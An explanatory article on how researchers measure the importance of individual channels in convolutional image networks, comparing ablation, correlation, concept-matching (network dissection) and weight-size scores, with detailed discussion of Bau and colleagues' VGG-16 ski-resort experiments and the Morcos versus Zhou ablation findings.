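# Measures of Channel Importance in Neural Networks: Ablation, Correlation and the Problem of Comparing Them

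## What a channel is and what it means to call one important

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, usually to sort them into categories. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's answers fit a large set of labelled examples. The image passes through a series of layers, each made up of parallel components called channels, or units. Each channel responds to some visual pattern that nobody chose in advance. Researchers have devised many "importance" scores to find out which units matter, but these scores often rank the same units differently, partly because they measure different things.

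Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) write in *Image Classification with CNNs* that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, which came from language processing, have since taken over. Research on unit importance still relies on convolutional networks. For example, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiments in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* on three convolutional networks from 2014 to 2018.

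### From an image to class scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The layer then slides the filter to the next position and repeats the calculation. The grid of results is the filter's activation map.

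Li and colleagues give the example of a 5 by 5 pixel filter applied to a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. The filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. It fits over the image in 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a 28 by 28 map. Six filters produce six maps, which the layer stacks.

The next layer takes this stack as its input, much as if it were an image with six colours instead of three. Stanford CS231n's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* explain that a filter is small in width and height but always runs through the full depth of its input. So every filter in the second layer draws on all six maps from the first. Between the layers, an operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After some layers, a second operation, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 square, which halves the width and height of every map. Filters in the first layer usually end up responding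 to edges and colour contrasts, and filters in deeper layers to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

A unit is one learned filter together with the map it produces. The Stanford notes use "neuron" for each entry in a map, while *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for the whole map, as does most work on importance. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, either at one position or summarised over all positions, for example by the average or maximum.

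The running example is VGG-16, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced. It has 13 convolutional layers and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of units per layer grows from 64 to 512 as pooling shrinks the maps. The last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map, so there are 196 activations per unit and about 100,000 in the layer.

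One more pooling step cuts each map to 7 by 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The first two have 4,096 outputs each, and the last has one output per category, called the class score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The original network sorted photographs into 1,000 object categories. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a version with 365 scene categories, such as "ski resort" and "bedroom".

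A conv5_3 unit therefore contributes to a class score through 49 pooled numbers. Each of these feeds 4,096 sums, so about 200,000 weights connect a single unit to the next layer, and two further layers mix the results again. No single weight gives the link between a snow unit and the score for "ski resort", so researchers have to measure it, and there is more than one way to do so.

### Four choices behind the word "important"

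The claim that a unit in conv5_3 is important is incomplete unless researchers also specify what they did to the unit or calculated about it, which outcome they examined, which images they used, and whether they studied the unit alone or with others.

An intervention changes the network and runs it again, whereas a statistic needs only a record of the unchanged network running. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) applies both to the same neurons of a language model. The intervention score is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer when a neuron's output is set to zero. The statistical score is how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the type of input. It does not use the model's answers, so the two scores can disagree. Results also depend on the type of intervention. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average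 activation did more damage than fixing them at zero.

The outcome can be as broad as accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly. The 365-scene VGG-16, for example, gets 53.3% right, while random guessing would get 0.27%. The outcome can also be accuracy on a single class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a unit that responds to beds in AlexNet, an older network trained on the same 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points. When every class has the same number of images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. The outcome can be narrower still, such as the class score for one photograph. If a unit's map is zero everywhere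 on that photograph, setting it to zero doesn't change the score, even if it changes the scores for other photographs.

Plain accuracy can be misleading for a single class. On a set with 365 equally sized classes, a program that answered "not a ski resort" to every image would be right 364 times in 365, an accuracy of 99.7%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of ski resorts that the program recognises and the share of other images that it correctly rejects. The program that always answers "no" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance. Bau and colleagues use balanced accuracy for single classes, while Zhou and colleagues count only the share of a class's own images that the network labels correctly. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, removing a unit might lead the network to label far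 too many images "ski resort", which would raise the share of ski resorts it recognises but lower its balanced accuracy.

Researchers usually require held-out images, meaning images that played no part in training the network or in picking the units under test. Bau and colleagues, for instance, rank units on training images, then remove the top-ranked ones and measure the effect on validation images that were not used in training. They need separate images because the 20 most damaging units out of 512 owe their rank partly to luck, and a second measurement on the same images would include the same luck. Sample size also matters. The validation set has 100 images per class, so a single photograph can cause a one-point drop in accuracy on a class's own images. Some images are only partly held out. Simonyan and Zisserman lowered the learning rate whenever accuracy on their validation images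 stopped improving, and then used those images as the test set for most experiments.

A unit's measured importance also depends on the other units in the network. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may not reduce performance, while removing both greatly reduces it. If a class depends on two units jointly, removing either does all the damage, so adding their individual scores counts that damage twice. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that relying on single-unit ablation could explain conflicting results in the earlier literature.

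### Four families of measure

Ablation sets a unit's output to a fixed or substitute value, leaves the rest of the network as it was, and measures the change in the outcome. Correlational rankings order units by a statistic relating their recorded activations to the labels or outputs, with no intervention. Attribution scores estimate a unit's contribution to an output from gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes) or from a fitted model, which avoids ablating every unit in turn. Weight-size measures sum the magnitudes of the weights in a unit's filter and need no images.

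Ablation takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to want alternatives. Switching off each of the 512 units in conv5_3 in turn and running 36,500 validation images each time takes almost 19 million image evaluations for that layer alone. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) looks for properties of units that correlate with the accuracy drop, so that researchers could estimate a unit's importance without ablating it.

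"Correlate" has two common meanings in this literature. The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation after replacing each number by its rank, so it reaches 1 whenever the two lists have the same order. For example, if four units have weight sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and removing each one lowers accuracy by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 10 points respectively, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical. The Pearson correlation is about 0.79 because the last drop is far above the line through the first three.

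Pearson and Spearman correlations tend to serve different purposes. Zhou and colleagues score a unit by the Pearson correlation between its activation and the probability that the network gives to a class, and use Spearman correlations to check how well such scores agree with the damage from ablation. Spearman is usually safer for comparing rankings, since a few very damaging units can dominate a Pearson correlation.

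### What a unit responds to, what it carries and what the network uses it for

Even with all four choices stated, a score may not measure what the reader wants to know. The reader may want to know what a unit responds to, what information it carries, or whether the network relies on it. Unit 150 in conv5_3 has high activations on airplanes, although no training label named airplanes. Its peak activation also helps predict whether a new photograph contains an airplane, and Bau and colleagues got 85.6% balanced accuracy from a simple threshold. Neither fact establishes whether the network relies on the unit to recognise a hangar or a runway. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) matches the three questions to methods from neuroscience. Encoders predict a unit's activity from features of the input, decoders predict the features from the activity, and causal interventions such as ablation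 test whether the network relies on the unit.

A unit may carry a little information about many classes without strongly favouring any of them, so measures of response and information can give different results. Morcos and colleagues saw this across whole networks with batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training. It made units less selective for single classes but increased the information they held about class.

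A network's activations can contain information that the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a decoder could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, though a decoder could recover little about the count. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is relevant to a goal, information in a format that later stages can read, and information that those stages use. For example, signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but it becomes easy to read out only after much further processing.

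Ablation comes closest to measuring use, but it doesn't fully show what the network uses a unit *for*. The same drop in accuracy may fit several accounts of what the unit does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about interventions in general. The size of the drop also depends on the other units in the layer. Safaai and colleagues removed single channels and then rebuilt the missing output from eight others in the same layer. Where the removal had done measurable harm, the substitute helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. A unit can therefore have a low ablation score either because it does nothing or because other units duplicate its useful work.

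### Who needs the answer

People who want to explain a network care about particular classes or mistakes, and about a unit's role as well as its effect. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, gives debugging and direct editing as motives. People who want to edit a network's output have different needs. The thesis describes a painting program that adds doors to a generated picture by activating a set of door units, and a good set for this purpose changes only the doors.

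Engineers who shrink networks by pruning want to know which units they can delete. They remove many units at once and mostly watch overall performance. *OFA-Diffusion Compression* (2026), which prunes image generators, defines a channel's importance as the change in training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) when the channel is removed, and estimates that change with a gradient formula. For pruning, a unit that carries plenty of information about the task but has close substitutes is a good candidate for deletion. Unless the network was meant for classifying pictures of hostels, AlexNet's bed unit would look like a good candidate too, because removing it lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

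## What Bau and colleagues measured in 2020

In 2020, Bau and colleagues made two separate measurements on the units of VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes. The first gives a unit a label, such as "snow" or "airplane", according to where in a photograph the unit is most active. The second switches the unit off and records how much worse the network gets at recognising each scene class. Only the second measures how important a unit is to a class, which researchers need to know to explain how the network recognises a scene. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the paper's main example uses both: the four units that matter most to "ski resort" have the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

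### How a unit gets its label

The labelling method, network dissection, dates from 2017. Earlier researchers had shown people the image regions that activated a unit most and asked whether the unit was detecting an object. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) thought this impractical for ever larger networks. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the process. They built Broden, a collection of images with regions labelled by the objects, parts, materials and textures they show, and checked which labelled regions overlapped with the regions that activated each unit.

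This first version measured only how well units match concepts. On the 2020 paper's project page, Bau and colleagues trace the next step to their 2019 work on image generators, in which they began switching units on and off and replaced the hand-labelled images with a segmentation network. This second neural network predicts which concepts are present at each pixel. With it, researchers can test a classifier on the kind of images the classifier was trained on, and can also analyse generated images.

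The segmentation network in the 2020 paper can recognise 335 object classes, 1,452 object parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,823, although the main text gives the total as 1,825 concepts. For each object class, Bau and colleagues added the object's top, bottom, left and right halves as four extra parts, which would account for 1,340 of the 1,452.

To label a unit, the method first enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image by interpolation. It then pools the positions from all the images and finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. This activation is the unit's threshold, and the positions above it are the unit's active region. Because each unit has its own threshold, a unit that produces large numbers has no advantage.

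The next step compares that region with the region where the segmentation network finds a concept. The score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(u, c) = P(concept c is present **and** unit u is above its threshold) / P(concept c is present **or** unit u is above its threshold)

Here P is the share of positions across all validation images. Each unit receives a score for every concept, and its label is the concept with the highest score. Bau and colleagues chart the concepts in a layer using only units whose best IoU is at least 4%.

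IoU values such as 4%, or the 9.0% that unit 150 scores for airplanes, look very low largely because the size of the active region is fixed. Suppose the unit is above its threshold at 10,000 of a million positions, airplanes cover 2,000 positions (an invented figure), and the two regions overlap at 990. The union is then 11,010 positions and the IoU is 9.0%, although the unit covers about half of the airplane area. Even if it covered all of it, the IoU would be only 20%, because the active region is five times as large as the airplane area.

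The same arithmetic also limits the scores of very common concepts. The overlap can't exceed 1% of positions, so a concept that covers 10% of them can score at most 10%, and one that covers more than a quarter can't reach the 4% cut-off. IoU scores for concepts of different sizes are therefore not quite comparable. Scores from 2017 and 2020 are not quite comparable either, because the 2017 threshold was the top 0.5% of positions.

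If a unit's activity had nothing to do with a concept, the expected IoU would be 1% or less, whatever the concept's size. So 4% is well above chance for any one concept. But each unit is assigned the best match from more than 1,800 concepts, which makes it easier to reach 4% by luck. A control experiment from the 2017 work, which Bau retells in the thesis, addresses this. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, which together matched 72 concepts at the 4% level. The researchers then replaced the units with random mixtures of units. The mixtures contained the same information and would support the same classification accuracy, yet they matched only 18 concepts. Since the mixtures were compared with just as many concepts, the number of comparisons can't explain the difference.

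Bau and colleagues found that units in the conv5_3 layer of VGG-16 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, with several concepts matching more than one unit. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, units matched 28 object classes and 25 parts. The training labels did not include any of these objects. Even the photographs in the five aviation classes, such as "hangar" and "runway", don't always contain an airplane.

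The segmentation network and its list of concepts limit how accurate the labels can be. The network's mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials, so each unit is compared with an imperfect reference. The best match on the list can also miss what is distinctive about a unit. For example, unit 208 has the label "person top", meaning the upper half of a person, but Bau looked at its responses across many photographs and describes it as specific to people wearing hats.

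This procedure does not use the network's predictions. Without its three fully connected layers, VGG-16 could no longer classify images, but every unit in conv5_3 would keep the same label and IoU.

### Switching units off

The importance test starts from the question that the labels leave open, which is whether the match between a unit and "tree" is a coincidence or part of how the network works. Bau and colleagues set one unit to zero at every position and test how well the network can tell one scene class from the other 364. The unit's importance for that class is its class accuracy drop:

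importance(u, k) = balanced accuracy on class k with all units − balanced accuracy on class k with unit u at zero

The layer conv5_3 has 512 units and there are 365 classes, so the test produces 186,880 numbers, one for each pair of unit and class, whereas labelling produces one label per unit. Some of the numbers can be negative, since removing a unit can make the network better at recognising a class.

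Bau and colleagues don't retrain the network after removing a unit. Researchers who compress networks usually do, and they have found that a retrained network can recover its overall accuracy after losing many units. Bau and colleagues want to know what the network relies on as it stands. If they retrained it, the remaining weights could adjust to compensate for the missing unit, and the drop in accuracy would instead show how well the network could learn to function without that unit.

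Bau and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they turned VGG-16's 365 class scores into "ski resort" or "not a ski resort". They say only that the two-way problem is balanced. The simplest rule would be to count an image as a ski resort when that class has the highest score. Another would be to compare the ski resort score with a fixed cut-off. These rules could give different accuracies and might rank some units differently, so anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers exactly has to take the rule from the code that Bau and colleagues released with the paper.

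The rule affects how to read the results. The intact network's balanced accuracy on ski resorts is 81.4%, so the share of ski resorts it accepts and the share of other images it rejects add up to 162.8%. Under the highest-score rule, the network would probably reject nearly all other images and so accept about 63% of ski resorts. Under a cut-off rule, it could accept 80% of ski resorts and reject 83% of other images, for example.

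### The ski resort units

Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one reduced ski resort accuracy, then removed sets of them together. The accuracies below are for the validation images.

| Units of conv5_3 left in place | Ski resort (balanced accuracy) | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
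| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 0.27% |

The intact network's margin over chance is 31.4 points. Removing four units cuts it by more than half, and removing 20 cuts it by almost nine tenths. With only those 20 units, the network keeps almost nine tenths of the margin.

Ski resort accuracy can collapse while accuracy over all classes falls by only 0.7 points, because one class in 365 has little effect on the average. If the share of ski resort images that the network recognises fell from about 63% to about 7%, as the highest-score rule would suggest, that would lower all-class accuracy by just 0.15 points. The remaining 0.55 points must come from other classes, so removing the 20 units lowers accuracy there too. This small loss also serves as a control, because the 20 ski resort units are more or less an arbitrary set for a class like "kitchen". Removing them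 lowers the average class's accuracy by about half a point, so the collapse on ski resorts isn't a general effect of losing 20 units.

The last experiment in the table seems even stranger, because the network gets about 98% of images wrong on the all-class test but keeps most of its ski resort accuracy. For a photograph of a kitchen, only "kitchen" is correct on the all-class test, but any answer except "ski resort" is correct on the ski resort test, even "bathroom". With 492 units removed, the network has lost most of what it needs to tell kitchens from bathrooms, but it still responds to snow and mountains.

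Balanced accuracy also makes this stripped-down network look slightly better than it is. A score of 77.7% could come, for instance, from accepting 65% of ski resorts and rejecting 90.4% of everything else. On the validation set, the network would then correctly label 65 ski resorts and wrongly label about 3,500 other photographs as ski resorts. The 20 units clearly hold most of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but the result doesn't mean that they make a usable ski resort detector by themselves.

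Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, with a separate set of 20 units for each. Without its 20 most important units, the network's accuracy on a class averaged 53.0%. With only those 20 units, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6%, which seems to mean percentage points, since the paper describes the fall from 81.4% to 77.7% for ski resorts as 3.7%. The ski resort result is therefore typical, although accuracy without the top 20 units is slightly lower for the average class than for ski resorts.

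Bau and colleagues also removed units in steps, starting from either the least important or the most important. Removing the least important units could improve accuracy on ski resorts. This might be because some units push the ski resort score in the wrong direction, but it could also happen if zeroing them only shifts the balance between false positives and false negatives.

Adversarial attacks provide some independent support for the rankings. In these attacks, an algorithm makes changes to an image that people can't see but that cause the network to give the wrong answer. Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network labelled it "bedroom". Activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas in parts of the picture that contained none of these things. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak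 activation changed most were the ones that mattered most to the original class and to the false one. The attack algorithm did not use the ablation results, so I would count this as evidence that the ranking picks out units involved in producing the network's answer. It is weaker evidence than ablation, because some units may change only as a side effect of the attack.

### Whether units with clear labels matter more

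Labelling and ablation are separate measurements. To see whether they are related, Bau and colleagues took the four most important units for each class and counted how many of these lists each unit appears on. There are 1,460 places on the lists and 512 units, so the average unit appears on nearly three. Units that appear on more lists tend to have a higher IoU with their best-matching concept.

One plausible explanation is that a network with many scenes to recognise benefits from reusable parts. A tree unit helps with parks, orchards and ski resorts, and people are likely to have a word for something that recurs in so many places. The scoring method could also contribute by favouring units for common objects. These objects may be easier for the segmentation network to find, and they cover more of the image area, which raises the highest IoU a unit can reach as long as the object covers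 less than 1% of positions.

Either way, this is a tendency across units, based on how many classes each unit matters to, so a unit's IoU doesn't show how important it is for a given class. The airplane unit has a respectable IoU, but there is no reason to expect that removing it would much affect how well the network recognizes ski resorts.

The paper also reports, with measurements in the supplement, that the units important to a class are mostly positively correlated with it, meaning that they tend to be more active on images of that class. This fits the idea that units mainly supply evidence for a class. The result wasn't guaranteed, since a unit for beds might help the network recognize ski resorts by ruling out bedrooms. The finding doesn't imply that most units positively correlated with a class are important to it, so a ranking by correlation could still put many unimportant ones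 near the top.

### What the classifier test leaves open

Bau and colleagues labelled units in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, but the importance results in the main text come from conv5_3 alone. This layer has the most object detectors, so it is the layer where a few units are most likely to account for a class. Edge and texture units in the early layers feed into almost all later units, so removing them may spread the damage much more evenly across classes.

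The test also removes units only by setting them to zero, and other substitute values can give a unit a different score. Zeroing 492 units at once gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training. It is rather surprising that the network still does well on the ski resort test, and the 2.1% accuracy over all classes may be partly due to the unfamiliar input as well as the missing information.

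The ranking scores units one at a time, so the 20 units with the largest individual effects may not be the 20 that do the most damage when removed together. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to check. Redundant units could also end up among the bottom 492. The set experiments limit this problem somewhat. If the bottom 492 contained good substitutes for the top 20, removing the top 20 wouldn't bring accuracy close to chance. If they contained many pairs of units that were essential for recognizing ski resorts but missed by the ranking, removing all 492 would lower accuracy by more than 3.7 points. So the ranking seems to miss little about the set of 20 as a whole, though the order within the set is much less certain.

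It is harder to determine what the unit does for the class. In the thesis, Bau discusses the unit that responds to hats. Removing it lowers accuracy on "baseball field" and "construction site", which might mean that the network can no longer detect baseball caps and helmets. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial, because nobody can directly check what a classifier detects once the unit is gone. The accuracy drop shows that the network relied on the unit for these classes. The claim that it used the unit to detect hats is inferred from the unit's label, and the unit might be responding to something else that baseball fields and construction sites have in common.

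### The generator experiments run the other way round

This difficulty led Bau to networks that produce images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns to turn a list of random numbers into an image that resembles its training photographs. If a researcher switches off a unit in a GAN, the effect appears in the image.

Bau and colleagues first labelled the units of a GAN that generates images of kitchens. They used the same procedure as for the classifier, except that the segmented image was the network's output instead of its input. A layer in the middle of the network was best for finding labelled units, with 19 that matched whole objects, 41 that matched parts of objects, one that matched a material and six that matched colours.

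One of the part units, number 314, responds to windows. Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to distinguish 800 generated kitchens with large windows from 800 without. A threshold on this activation classified 78.2% of the images correctly. Yet the GAN often generated large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so the unit is not necessary for them, and other units must be able to produce them too.

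To find out what the units cause, the researchers turned to a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They had ranked the classifier's units by the damage from ablation before looking at the labels. With the GAN they started from a label instead, ranking units by IoU with "tree", removing the 20 with the highest scores, and measuring the effect on the trees. Over 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and the GAN filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

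They also ran the reverse experiment, forcing 20 door units up to their 1% threshold values at a chosen location. This often added a door whose size and style suited the building, especially where there had been a window. Forcing the same units to the same values in the sky or on a tree produced almost no doors. So even in a generator, a unit's effect depends on the rest of the network's activity at that location.

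The church experiments directly test whether concept match predicts a causal effect, and for trees and doors it does. They don't show that IoU finds the *most* influential units, because nearly half of the tree pixels remained, and some of the units that drew them may have had a low IoU. The measurement also isn't fully independent, since it relies on a segmentation network both to choose the tree units and to count the remaining trees.

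Bau and colleagues also measured very different outcomes in the generator and the classifier. For the generator, they measured the area of an object in a picture, and for the classifier, accuracy on a class, which Zhou and colleagues had also measured in their 2018 ablation study. A high IoU with "tree" is a reasonable guide to which units draw trees, but a much less direct guide to which units a classifier needs for "ski resort", because that also depends on how much the later layers use trees to recognise ski resorts.

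### When later papers take the label for the importance score

The paper ranks units by IoU in one half and by ablation in the other, so it isn't surprising that later descriptions sometimes confuse the two measures. For example, in the review of earlier work in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) write that Bau and colleagues quantified the importance of a neuron's "feature representation" by checking how consistently neurons agree with semantic concepts. This describes IoU, although their introduction correctly lists the 2020 paper among studies that deactivate whole units.

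The slip does no harm to their own experiments, which concern individual weights, but it would matter to anyone using "Bau's importance measure" as the reference ranking for testing a new score. With IoU as the reference, a new score would do well if it ranked easily named units highly, whether or not the network depends on them. There would also be only one ranking for all 365 classes, so the snow unit would have the same rank for "ski resort" as for "bedroom". With the drop in class accuracy as the reference, each class has its own ranking, and a new score has to predict which units the network depends on for that class.

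## Why the answer changes between overall accuracy and single classes

Removing a unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on one class but barely change its overall accuracy, because the loss is averaged over hundreds of classes. This explains why two groups that ablated units two years before Bau and colleagues published their ski resort results seemed to contradict each other. Morcos and colleagues found that units which respond mainly to one class matter no more to overall performance than units which respond to many, and suggested that these single-class units might even do harm. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the test one class at a time and found that removing a single unit could lower accuracy on a class by as much as 50 percentage points. It is less clear how far to trust a large loss that researchers found by searching hundreds of classes for the worst one.

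### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. This led them to ask whether networks depend on the units that researchers most often single out, those that respond to one class.

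They used three networks: a small fully connected one for MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10's tiny photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. For each unit they calculated class selectivity, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most with its mean activation on all other classes. Then they set the unit to zero and recorded the change in the network's loss on test images. Loss depends on how much probability the network assigns to the right answer, so it can rise even when no predicted label changes.

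In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Mutual information, which also counts units that carry a little information about many classes, was a poor predictor too.

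The suggestion that selective units may be harmful rests on these correlations and on the finding that batch normalization, which helps training, makes units less selective. This is weak evidence, since batch normalization also changes many other things. Morcos and colleagues also warned that they had not measured selectivity for features, such as beds or wheels. Later descriptions sometimes leave out this caveat. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite the paper as showing that "interpretable" neurons matter no more than others. But a unit that detects trees is easy to interpret and can still have low class selectivity, because trees appear in many kinds of scene.

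Ranking all of a network's units together can also mislead, because selectivity rises with depth, while Morcos and colleagues found that ablations do more damage in early layers. This could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage across the network even if selective units mattered more within every layer. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) made this argument in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* and tested it on fully connected networks. They removed units cumulatively, in order of mutual information or of a related measure of selectivity. Neither measure predicted damage well across whole networks. Within single layers of networks that use ReLU, removing the highest-ranked units generally did more damage than removing random ones, though the pattern was weak with batch normalization. In one layer, only about 70 of 250 units seemed to be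 active, so the ranking there may have done little more than separate active units from inactive ones.

Pooling the layers can't fully explain the negative correlation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated it layer by layer and found it mostly within the early layers. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) also found negative correlations within single layers close to the output. In the first fully connected layer, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. In the next layer it was about −0.1 for both. So in some layers, more selective units tend to contribute less to overall performance.

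### The same test, class by class

Zhou and colleagues also used ablation, but measured its effect on individual classes. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 scene classes. For each unit, they recorded how much accuracy dropped on every class and used the largest drop, called the maximum class accuracy drop, as the summary.

Removing AlexNet's bed unit lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 points on "bedroom". Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is a total of roughly 73 points across the 365 classes. These two classes account for 38 of those points. The other 363 lost about a tenth of a point each on average, though some lost more and a few gained slightly.

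Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on "fountain" and "hot spring". More than half of the units in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed individually, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

The two measures can rank the same units in opposite orders. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes and leaves the rest unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy by 1 point on all 365 classes. Overall accuracy falls by 0.11 points without A and by 1 point without B, so B looks about nine times as important. By maximum class accuracy drop, A looks 20 times as important as B. Unit A is probably the more selective of the two, so a study of overall accuracy would find that selective units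 matter less.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units in random order made almost no difference.

### Which attributes go with which kind of damage

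Zhou and colleagues then checked four attributes of AlexNet's units against both kinds of damage. Their paper records accuracy drops as negative numbers, so a "negative correlation" with the drop means that removing units with more of the attribute does more damage. The table therefore gives the directions in words.

| Units with a higher… | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
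|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | less | more, with a strong relationship |
| Class correlation | less | more, with a strong relationship |
| Concept match (IoU) | less | more, with a weaker relationship |
| L1 norm (weight size) | more | more |

For selectivity and class correlation (the correlation between activation and predicted probability), Zhou and colleagues used the highest values over all classes. The first row matches the result of Morcos and colleagues for overall accuracy but reverses it for the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues think the relationship with IoU is weaker because units that match a concept spread their contribution over many classes. Bau and colleagues later found that units with a higher IoU tend to be important to more classes, which fits this explanation.

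Unlike the other measures, the L1 norm correlates with both the drop in overall accuracy and the drop in accuracy on single classes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its success in pruning. It also fits a side result from Morcos and colleagues, who found no correlation between selectivity and the L1 norm in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network.

Knowing which class a unit is important to is more useful than knowing only that it is important to some class. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. They fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three copies to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, then tested it on the other two copies. The classifier was right for 38.7% of units when it used each unit's match with each concept, 38.3% with class correlation, 38.1% with selectivity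 and 39.1% with an average of all three predictions.

These figures are far above the 0.3% expected from random guessing, but they don't show which attribute is best. Two copies of conv5 have 512 units in total, so concept match predicted the right class for 198 units, class correlation for 196 and selectivity for 195. Differences this small are well within chance. The predictions were wrong for about three units in five, so none of these attributes can replace ablation for finding the class that depends most on a given unit.

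### How much of the largest drop could be luck

Maximum class accuracy drop can exaggerate a unit's importance by chance. Zhou and colleagues took the largest drop among 365 classes for Places, with 200 validation images each, and among 1,000 classes for ImageNet, with 50 each. Even if a unit had no real effect on any class, removing it would cause a few more errors in some class because of which validation images were chosen, and that drop would become the unit's score.

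The same images are tested before and after the ablation, so a class's accuracy changes only when the answers for some of its images switch between right and wrong. For a rough estimate of the drops that chance alone would produce, suppose that a share f of the class's n images switch, and that either direction is equally likely. The drop then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(f/n). The largest of 365 such drops is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above zero, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above.

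| | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 365 | 1,000 |
| Validation images per class | 200 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of one class's drop, if 5% of answers switch | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Expected largest drop from luck alone, if 5% switch | about 5 points | about 10 points |
| Share of answers that must switch for luck alone to give 10 points | 23% | 5% |

The 5% is an assumption, since Zhou and colleagues report the net change in accuracy, not the number of answers that switch. The calculation also wrongly treats classes as independent and equally unstable. Still, a 10-point maximum on ImageNet could easily be chance. For chance to explain the Places result, removing one of 256 units would have to switch almost a quarter of all answers, which seems unlikely.

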